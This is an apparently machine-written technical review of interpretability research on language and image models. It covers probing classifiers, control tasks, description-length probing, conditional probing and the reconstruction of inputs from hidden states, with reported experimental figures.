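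The result depends on the choice of V, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) that the probe should have the same form as a part of the model, so that it measures what that part could extract. They built a probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads and trained it to predict which word in a sentence depends on which. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits of information about an English sentence's grammatical tree from BERT's vectors, out of an estimated 31.2. It extracted far less from the vectors of an untrained network with the same architecture, so measuring usable information can detect an effect of training that measuring mutual information can't.

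Even so, 28.0 bits is only an upper limit on what such a head might use. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of the attention weights from BERT's own heads closely resembled grammatical trees.

### Whether the model uses what a decoder finds

The model's own prediction head is also a decoder, and it often extracts less information than a trained probe. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B, a left-to-right model, through its training. Early on, a probe could decode from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the head's output did not yet reflect the difference. The head's preference between two verb forms depends only on the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix, and the information about the subject lay in another direction. A gap can remain after training. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested sentences like "Anna promised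 Ben to leave", which require the model to track who is leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe was always right, while the prediction head and the model's answers were both right 79.2% of the time.

A probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. One test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) included only trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. A linear probe on the last layer identified the correct candidate in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

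However, a wrong answer doesn't show where the model failed to use the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that a model could always choose the first option even though the second option's score perfectly reveals the right answer. For example, the first option might always score 5, while the second scores 2 when it is correct and 1 when it isn't. The output scores then contain the information, which is lost only when the model picks the higher-scoring option.

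To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced an early method for this in *Amnesic Probing*. To test whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, they trained a linear classifier to identify parts of speech from the hidden states in its last layer. They projected the hidden states to remove the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's prediction head. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

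| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

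Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high rate because the words were visible in the input. Removing part-of-speech information lowered this accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries didn't lower it, although probes could find that information easily. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

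BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite the lack of damage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. When the words were masked, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret when the method removes too much of the representation. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of 768 directions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so the result is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in particular.

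Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used a simpler task with a known correct solution. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the right opening one. Probes could recover the number of open brackets at each point, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4.

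But when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that the seemingly unused directions do affect it. An intervention on a direction that has no effect at one place in a model therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses that direction somewhere else.

### Information that counts for one question and against another

Whether a model uses information can also depend on what it has to answer. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studied this in language and image models. A small change in the hidden state affects an output score by approximately

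τ = Σ_k ℓ_k δ_k,

where δ_k is the change in unit *k* and ℓ_k is the sensitivity of the score to that unit. Suppose four units each change by 1, and the sensitivities are 3, 2, −2 and −3. A probe could detect the change in any one of the units, but the total effect on the score is zero. For another question, the sensitivities might be 3, 2, −2 and 1, and the same change would raise the score by 4.

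The language experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with prompts that paired two names with attributes. The target was whether the two attributes were the same or different, like the label in the two-bit example. Shu divided the hidden state into four separate blocks of numbers. In each block, a single direction was enough to distinguish "same" from "different" for all 256 new pairs of names, even when the question asked about the other name. The models had evidently converted the comparison into a form that a linear decoder can extract, and had spread it widely across the hidden state.

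Shu then added the same vector representing this information under two presentations of the question. In Qwen2.5, its average effect on the choice between "red" and "blue" was 0.0065 logits under one presentation and −0.0018 under the other. Under the second presentation, the model still chose correctly between the two words 81.7% of the time, so the reversal wasn't just due to the model failing at the task. In Llama, the effect stayed positive for these two answers. The presentations also differed in length and in the position of the question, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal.

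Shu weakened how strongly 384 units in an image classifier responded to a change in the background of bird photographs. In the same run, this increased the background's average effect on the choice between one pair of species and reduced it for another pair. A second group of units showed the opposite pattern. The units' role therefore depends on which species are being compared, but the effects were only a few ten-thousandths of a logit, so they don't show that this often changes the classifier's choice.

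Shu uses reconstructed images only to suggest hypotheses, then tests those hypotheses by intervention. Testing is needed because a reconstruction can include information that the network's output lacks. Suppose a network outputs only the length of its input vector, so the input (3, 4) gives 5. Some reconstruction methods multiply the output by the network's derivatives at the original input, which here are (0.6, 0.8), and get exactly (3, 4). But the output doesn't contain the vector's direction, since (5, 0) also gives 5. The direction came from the derivatives, which the method computed using the original input. SIPIT and trained inverters avoid this particular error because they never receive the original input.

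### What a failed reconstruction shows

When a decoder recovers something from a hidden state, the state contains at least that much information, but when a decoder fails, the information may still be there. HardPrompts, for example, recovered none of the prompts that SIPIT recovered in full. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, missing information is not the reason. This holds as long as rounding or noise hasn't made different inputs indistinguishable.

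A failed reconstruction can still show that a particular family of decoders can extract little information, but only if the trained decoder is close to the best in that family. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error in an estimate of usable information. For typical families, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The limit is higher for more complex families. If a linear probe fails after training on plenty of data, that is therefore good evidence that no linear probe would succeed. Bell's inverter for Mistral 7B memorised its training examples, so its failure shows much less.

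### Is injectivity a sound foundation for probing?

Nikolaou and colleagues write that injectivity provides "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses", because the last hidden state faithfully encodes the whole input. They are right about recovering text, since injectivity is why an exact match in a search identifies the original prompt.

Injectivity means that different inputs produce different representations, so any property of the input is recoverable in principle. This is true of trained and untrained models, and of early and late layers, so recoverability alone doesn't show what a model has learned. Results are more informative when they show how simple a decoder can be and still succeed, especially if the same decoder fails on an untrained network.

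*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim about causal analyses more directly. It uses injectivity as a premise in a proof that interventions can be uninformative too. The proof concerns a common test of whether a model follows a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a map that converts the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into a hidden state, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the model followed the algorithm.

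If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under a few further assumptions any network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm that solves that task. The hidden state determines the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would do and return a hidden state that produces the right output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". With a complex map, randomly initialized language models matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the tests, although they couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Interventions therefore need a restricted map, just as probes need a restricted decoder.

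Some evidence supports using only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses in non-linear form, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such variables. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which are bound to find mostly linear variables.

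## How can the probe's own knowledge be separated from what the hidden state holds?

Restricting a probe to linear maps limits what it can compute, but even a linear probe learns something from its training labels. If a hidden state encodes only that the word is "lawyer", a part-of-speech probe can still output "noun" because it learned that tag in training. An inverter has no labels to learn, but it has learned that "Tower" often follows "Eiffel", so it can produce "Tower" even when the hidden state encodes only "Eiffel".

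Researchers studying classifier probes were the first to develop ways of measuring how much the probe itself contributes to the result. The controls for inverters follow the same logic, but none is enough by itself.

### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn a task that has nothing to do with grammar. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed, so that "lawyer" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

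selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

They tested ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't make this probe more selective.

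Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes on that layer can rely more on word identity.

Accuracy on a control task, where each word is assigned a fixed random tag, depends on the hidden state as well as the probe. A probe can give "lawyer" its random tag only if it can recognize "lawyer" from the vector, so the task is partly a test of reconstruction. Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, may therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the vector encodes the word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case of this ambiguity. Its prompt-based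 probe got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues objected that the random tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorize words and ignore context.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a standard check, but researchers randomize labels in different ways, and some of the resulting tests are much weaker. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples, and its probes then scored 33.2% on a three-way task, about chance. Shuffling leaves no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so even a probe that memorized its training set would score at chance on them.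 The test can reveal mistakes such as test data leaking into the training set, but it can't measure how much a probe can learn by itself. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels and also got scores close to the baseline, within 0.3 percentage points.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a control that shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. This control is better suited to its data because hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often when transplanted, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen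 2.5 7B, so they must distinguish successful from failed states at the same position.

Some studies don't use control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count the letters in words, argues that it doesn't need one because no word appears in both its training and test data. The probe therefore can't label test words by memorizing the training words, but it could still use endings or other word parts that the two sets share.

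*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) recommends testing probes of many sizes. If selectivity starts to fall as the probe grows, the probe has become expressive enough to fit random labels, and its accuracy on the real task is less trustworthy. Repeated training runs are also needed to tell whether small differences in accuracy are meaningful. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that the same classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8% between runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions.

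### How much learning the answer takes

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this effort in bits. Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

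In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain the probe after every block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | **h**_i),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later labels.

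Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take one bit each. A probe that learns quickly might need only 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 900, for a total of 100 + 180 = 280 bits. A slower probe might need 0.9 bits for each of the next 400 labels and 0.2 for each of the last 500, for a total of 100 + 360 + 100 = 560 bits. Both probes end up equally good, at 0.2 bits per label, but the slower one needs twice as many bits in total.

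Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment, measuring description length as well as accuracy. On the word vectors that ELMo starts from, which ignore context, a probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. Judged by accuracy, the vectors seem to encode the random tags better, but the real tags took only 173 kilobits to transmit, compared with 302 for the random ones. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on the context-free vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

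A second version, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results. Its training procedure also removes unnecessary units from the probe. On the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Researchers still use description length, sometimes together with random labels. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the two to study a model of time series, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length to evaluate explanations of what language models do. Researchers who use the measure still have to choose a type of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

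### What the hidden state adds

Another way to separate the two sources is to give the probe the easy clues, such as the words themselves, and measure how much the hidden state improves its predictions. Suppose a vector encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A probe trained on this vector would do worse than one trained on the words, because most words aren't ambiguous. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the vector is less informative, even though it provides the information the words lack.

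In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by training one probe on a baseline B, such as the context-free word vector, and another on B together with the hidden state. The difference is the conditional form of usable information:

I_V(**h** → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, **h**).

When separate probes were used to predict parts of speech, ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits more than the word vectors, and its second layer 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, which gives the probe the word vectors along with the layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers came from a loss of information about the word's identity, which the probe can get from the word vectors anyway.

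The amount that hidden states add to a prediction can be small. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts which groups of physics questions make a model vulnerable to misleading shortcuts. Predictors that didn't use hidden states scored 0.705 on the ranking measure used for the chain-of-thought probes. Adding hidden states raised the score to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so there may be no gain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes also comparing a probe's score with a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts the answer, because a score that looks mediocre may be close to the best possible.

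### When the answer is text

For an inverter, the obvious baseline is the text so far. The activation's contribution to a token is

gain_i = log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, **h**) − log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where the second probability comes from a decoder without the activation. Adding up the gains gives the contribution to the whole text.

Take a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower, then Paris, then a person with a rare surname. The probabilities here are invented:

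| Token | Probability without the activation | Probability with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.88 | log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits |
| The surname | 0.0001 | 0.5 | log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits |

Token accuracy counts "Paris" and the surname equally. The inverter is more likely to get "Paris" right, but the activation contributes about 90 times as many bits to the surname.

A token with a probability of 0.80 can gain at most 0.32 bits, however clearly the activation encodes it, so the small gain doesn't show that the activation lacks information about "Paris". To test whether it does, a researcher would need a text in which "Paris" is unlikely.

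The gain also depends on how good the decoder without the activation is. If a poorly matched decoder gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.20, the same 0.88 would look like a gain of 2.1 bits. The extra two bits would come from the inverter's better knowledge of this kind of text. The two decoders should therefore have the same design and training texts. Kuratov and colleagues met this condition when they measured the capacity of a vector, because they used the same frozen model with and without the vector.

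### Controls for an inverter

Five controls rule out different explanations for a good reconstruction.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | The decoder has to guess the text unaided | The text was predictable anyway |
| Mismatched activations | Each text gets the activation of another text | The output doesn't depend on the activation |
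| Random tokens | The input is no longer normal language | Knowledge of language filled the gaps |
| Unfamiliar text | The test texts differ from the training texts | The decoder reused passages or patterns it had learned |
| Untrained network | The activations come from a network with random weights | Success depends on what the model learned |

Researchers have compared probes with unaided decoders since at least Adi and colleagues, whose classifiers could often guess word order without the sentence vector. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) compared an inverter, which reconstructs sentences from their embeddings, with a GPT-2 baseline. GPT-2 had to continue each sentence from its first token without the embedding. The inverter's sentences were much closer to the originals.

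Researchers can pair hidden states with the wrong texts before or after training the probe, and the results mean different things. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) did this before training in *Rep2Text*. Their inverter converts the last token's hidden state into 16 vectors for a frozen language model, which then writes the text. They trained one version on Mistral 7B's hidden states for 16-token Wikipedia excerpts, and another on the same material with each hidden state paired with an unrelated excerpt. They scored both with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the original and reconstructed texts contain in the same order. The score was 0.474 for the correct pairs and 0.076 for the mismatched ones.

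An inverter trained on mismatched pairs can learn only what the texts are usually like, so it is in effect a decoder that doesn't see the activation. Its training loss was 3.078 per token, compared with 1.329 for an inverter trained on correct pairs. The difference is about 2.5 bits per token, or 40 bits per excerpt. This is only a rough estimate of how much the activation helps, because training losses include memorized examples and Zhao and colleagues' version of the loss doesn't measure bits exactly.

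*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) made the swap after decoding. It decoded lists of likely tokens from DeepSeek V3's hidden states at meaningless filler tokens, then had a second language model pick the right answer from each list. The second model succeeded in 74.6% of cases with the right list and 0.6% with a list from another example, so it was evidently not guessing from its own knowledge.

Swapping in another sentence's activation after training can exaggerate how much the right activation contributes, because the wrong one can mislead the decoder instead of just leaving it uninformed. If a decoder gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 with no activation, 0.88 with the right one, and 0.05 with one from a sentence about Rome, the right activation seems to contribute 4.1 bits when compared with the wrong one, but only 0.14 bits when compared with none.

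Replacing the activation with noise has a different problem, since noise is unlike the decoder's training inputs. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), which decodes text from brain recordings, therefore adds a control that shuffles the representations of real recordings among words. *BrainLLM* (2023) compares its decoder with one that gets shuffled brain recordings and another that gets no recordings.

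None of these comparisons limits how much the decoder's prior contributes once the activation has supplied a hint. One of Zhao and colleagues' test excerpts was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film and mentioned 18 films. Their inverter wrote about the 80th awards and 14 films. A version of Morris and colleagues' inverter wrote about the 59th awards and eight films, and scored a token F1 of 0.91. Anyone who knows Wikipedia's lists could produce most of this text from the topic alone, and both inverters got the two numbers wrong. Without the hint, the same decoder would write about something else and score near zero, so the control makes the activation look responsible for the whole sentence. Scoring each token separately avoids this problem, because the gain would be concentrated in the first words that reveal the topic.

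The same problem is more severe in research on reconstructing images from brain activity. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a powerful image generator can turn little more than a category into a realistic picture. Researchers have obtained convincing pictures from randomized brain data by generating many and keeping the best. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) attributes much of the field's apparent success to test images that resembled the training images and to details the generators made up. *BrainBits* (2024) restricts how much of the brain signal reaches the generator and finds that a small percentage of it is enough to produce seemingly faithful images. The same restriction would work on a hidden state. If reconstructions stayed just as good with a tenth of the hidden state's numbers, the decoder would need little of what the hidden state holds.

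A probe can't use knowledge of English to guess random tokens, so that knowledge can't explain how SIPIT recovers random sequences or how Kuratov and colleagues fit 792 random-word tokens into one vector. A failure is harder to interpret, because random text is unusual for both the model that produces the hidden state and the decoder. Adi and colleagues' decoder, for example, failed on shuffled sentences whose words were still in the vectors. Zhao and colleagues ran a milder test by training an inverter to write each excerpt backwards. ROUGE-L fell only from 0.474 to 0.410, so the inverter doesn't depend heavily on normal word order, though it could still rely on which words tend to occur together.

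Testing an inverter on unfamiliar text helps show whether it has learned more than the patterns of its training data. Zhao and colleagues took two inverters trained on Wikipedia and tested them on one-sentence summaries of clinical notes. For Mistral 7B, token F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.26 for their own inverter, and from 0.31 to 0.13 for their version of Morris and colleagues' inverter. Given the hidden state for a summary about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, the second inverter wrote about a man who was born and died in New York City, apparently following the standard opening of a Wikipedia biography.

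The better inverter's decoder was a 14-billion-parameter language model that had probably already seen plenty of medical text. The clinical notes were therefore an unfamiliar kind of text to the small network that converts the hidden state, but probably not to the decoder. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the decoder's size explains the advantage, because a 3-billion-parameter decoder did at least as well on Wikipedia. That comparison doesn't include clinical text or a decoder as small as the other inverter's T5-base. Kuratov and colleagues tested fan fiction published after October 2024, which their models could not have seen. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector contributed 4,769 bits on the fan fiction and 4,866 on old books that may have been in the training data, so memorized books can't explain their result. Facts about invented people are a stricter test, because no decoder can have learned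 them beforehand.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training made the text recoverable. If an inverter works as well on a network with random weights, the text is recoverable from the hidden state, but not because of training. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. Probes identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the random one. The difference was clearer in description length, which was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

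### Does training make a layer's input easier to recover?

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (October 2026) used the untrained network as their main comparison. They studied nine photograph classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, but no language models. They tried to recover each layer's own input from its output, so that the result would describe that layer instead of everything before it.

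Spiridonov and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same weights to many small patches of its input. They took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. They define the layer's recoverability as the fraction of variance the decoder explains on 8,000 new patches. This score includes a simple version of the no-activation control, because a decoder that always guesses the average patch would score 0.

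For every layer, they compared an encoder with the trained weights, one with random weights, and one trained together with the decoder to make reconstruction as good as possible. The third encoder is a reference for how much a layer of the same width could preserve, and it did better than the other two in nearly every layer. Low recoverability in a trained layer is therefore partly due to its weights, not just its width.

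Excluding layers that work on single positions, the decoder could reconstruct nearly all of the first layer's input in seven of the nine networks, but only 10% to 40% of the variance in the last layer's input. Compression mattered more consistently than depth. The compression ratio is the number of main directions in which a layer's input varies, divided by the layer's number of outputs. Among four ResNet50 layers with identical dimensions, the one with the least compressed input was the easiest to invert. The four compression ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and the recoverabilities, in the same order, were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

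Training usually made recovery slightly worse. Spiridonov and colleagues also tested four networks trained on smaller image collections, bringing the total to 13. In ten of the 13, average recoverability was lower with trained weights than with random weights. The difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one version of ResNet18. Several averages were close to zero, but they can hide larger, opposite effects in different layers. In SqueezeNet, the average difference was −0.006, but training raised recoverability by 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those that combine neighbouring positions.

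Trained and random weights differ in many ways, so Spiridonov and colleagues also copied properties of the trained weights into a random encoder one at a time. These properties included each weight matrix's singular vectors (the directions it responds to and produces), its singular values (how strongly it scales each direction), how often each output is active, and, in networks that had one, the settings of a normalization step.

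| Property copied from the trained weights | Effect on recoverability |
|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Higher in 11 of 13 networks |
| Singular values | Lower in all 13 |
| How often outputs are active | Lower in all 13 |
| Normalization settings | Lower in 9 of 10 |

Training probably aligns a layer with the directions in which its input varies most, which helps recovery, while other changes discard detail. These effects can nearly cancel. In ResNet50, training changed recoverability by only −0.003 overall, although copying the singular vectors raised it by 0.035, copying the singular values lowered it by 0.021, and copying the activity levels lowered it by 0.022. No single property explained the difference between trained and random weights in all networks. In five of the nine main networks, one property accounted for at least half of the difference by the researchers' measure, but they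 tried up to eight properties per network, so some of these results may be coincidences.

The random encoder also helped explain a difference between training tasks. The last layer of VGG16 had a recoverability of 0.98 in a network trained to distinguish 10 kinds of objects, and 0.75 in one trained on 100 kinds. The average difference across layers was 0.124 with the trained weights and 0.123 with random weights on the same inputs. The difference must therefore come from the inputs that reach each layer, not from the layer's own weights.

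Spiridonov and colleagues also tested whether larger decoders could fit noise. They trained these decoders on patches paired with the wrong outputs and required a score below 0.1 on new patches in at least 90% of cases, but only 58% met that limit. Scores above zero are surprising because mismatched pairs should teach a decoder nothing about new patches except their average. The way the score is calculated may explain part of this. The larger decoders also failed a test meant to show that widening them further would not help, so the recoverability figures are lower bounds. The main results use the linear decoder, whose comparison between trained and random weights had the same direction as the largest decoder's in 18 of 20 cases.

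A more serious limitation is that the encoder with higher recoverability doesn't always preserve more information. In a test with tiny black-and-white patches, Spiridonov and colleagues could calculate exactly how much information each encoder preserved. When they compared task-trained encoders with random ones, the linear decoder identified the more informative encoder only 67.8% of the time, while the best possible decoder did so 90.1% of the time. The score gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most, so an encoder can score well while losing many finer details. The small negative averages are therefore weak evidence that training removes information from these networks.

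## Which details of the input does a model component keep, and which does it drop?

Spiridonov and colleagues' recoverability score measures how much of a layer's input survives, but not which parts. A single reconstructed text makes every word look equally well recorded. For example, an inverter might write "The lawyer questioned the judge" even if replacing "judge" with "witness" would hardly change the activation.

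In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) looked for all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation. The activation keeps what these inputs have in common and drops what varies among them. The researchers used this method to work out how one small transformer counts letters and how another adds numbers, and why the second makes mistakes. Their interpretations of GPT-2 Small mostly agreed with earlier research, but those of the larger GPT-2 XL were more tentative.

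### Inputs that are close enough

If a model is injective, the preimage of an activation is a single input, which tells us nothing about what the activation drops. Huang and colleagues therefore also accept inputs whose activations lie within a small distance ε. For an activation **h**, a set X of allowed inputs, and a function *f* that gives the activation for an input, the ε-preimage is

B = { *x* in X : D(*f*(*x*), **h**) ≤ ε }.

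For the two small models, the distance D is ‖*f*(*x*) − **h**‖ / ‖**h**‖ and ε is 0.1, so two activations count as the same if they differ by at most a tenth of the length of **h**.

The toy model from the discussion of search shows how this works. Let a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, and let the hidden state at the second position be the second letter's number plus 0.1 times the first letter's. The prompt "b b" gives 2.2. Of the other eight two-letter prompts, the closest are "a b", which gives 2.1 at a distance of 0.1/2.2 ≈ 0.045, and "c b", which gives 2.4 at a distance of 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.091. The next closest, "c a", is at a distance of 0.36. With ε = 0.1, the ε-preimage is therefore "a b", "b b" and "c b". All three end in b and their first letters differ, so at this ε the hidden state keeps the second letter and drops the first. An exact search could still recover the first letter, because all nine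 prompts have different hidden states.

Spiridonov and colleagues faced the same problem in their test with black-and-white patches. Without noise, each patch would have had its own output, so every encoder would have preserved all the information. They therefore added noise to the outputs, which makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, much as ε does.

Small differences between hidden states are ignored because later parts of the model can use large ones more easily. In the addition model, Huang and colleagues examined the hidden state at the plus sign of 982 + 347 after the first layer. No two inputs give hidden states more than 0.0184 apart at this point, so with ε = 0.1 the ε-preimage contains every possible input. The first two digits were still recoverable, since the closest samples all began with 98. But the model wasn't using them, because its predictions barely changed when Huang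 and colleagues replaced the hidden state with its average over the test data.

### How the sampling works

There are usually far too many inputs to test them all, so Huang and colleagues train an inverter to propose candidates:

1. They train one inverter for all the places in the model they want to study. Along with each activation, it receives a label for where the activation came from.
2. They give it the activation of interest and sample many texts. To get more variety, they make the sampling more random and sometimes add noise to the activation.
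3. They run each sampled text through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the given one. They usually do this at every position and keep the smallest distance.
4. They compare the texts inside the ε-preimage with those outside it.

The third step ensures that every text counted as a member of the ε-preimage really is one, because the inverter's bad guesses fail the distance test. In ordinary sampling, the share of texts that passed ranged from 36.0% for GPT-2 XL to 88.6% for the addition model.

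The distance test also removes one effect of the decoder prior, because a plausible guess counts as evidence only if the original model gives it a similar activation. But the prior can still influence which members of the ε-preimage the inverter produces. If the inverter wrote only sentences about lawyers when "doctor" would have fitted equally well, a reader might wrongly conclude that the activation encodes "lawyer". Each sample would be correct, but the set would leave out other members of the preimage, so the activation would seem to keep more detail than it does.

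Training only partly discourages such gaps. Huang and colleagues argue that it does so because the inverter's loss is high on any input it neglects, but the loss penalizes the inverter only for missing the input that produced an activation, not for missing other inputs that produce similar ones. If the model is injective, a perfect inverter would always return the original input and would be useless for finding these other inputs. Huang and colleagues add the noise partly for this reason.

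The addition task has only 810,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could test completeness directly. For eight randomly chosen activations, they calculated the probability that the inverter would write each input. The inverter gave every member of the ε-preimage a higher probability than most inputs outside it. Members near the edge were sometimes unlikely to appear in ordinary sampling, but adding noise and sampling more randomly made them more likely.

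For the other tasks, the researchers wrote counterexamples, which were inputs that lacked the feature the samples seemed to share. These always fell outside the ε-preimage. This check is useful, but it can only rule out alternatives that somebody has thought of.

### Counting letters

The first model has two layers with one attention head each. Huang and colleagues trained it on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", where the number at the end is how many times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, and each letter occurs between one and nine times. The model gets 99.53% of new strings right.

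In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences. In one example, the letter was "g" and occurred three times. Just after attention, all the samples in the ε-preimage had "g" after the bar, but some contained four occurrences instead of three. Two of these were closer to the original than a sample with three. The activation thus encoded the letter clearly but the count only roughly.

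The rest of the layer, called the MLP, works on each position separately. After it, only samples with exactly three occurrences of "g" remained in the ε-preimage. In another example, the input had seven occurrences of "a". The closest sample with eight was 0.065 away before the MLP, inside the threshold of 0.1, and 0.158 away after it. The MLP had no new information about the string, but it enlarged differences in the count, making them easier for the next layer to detect.

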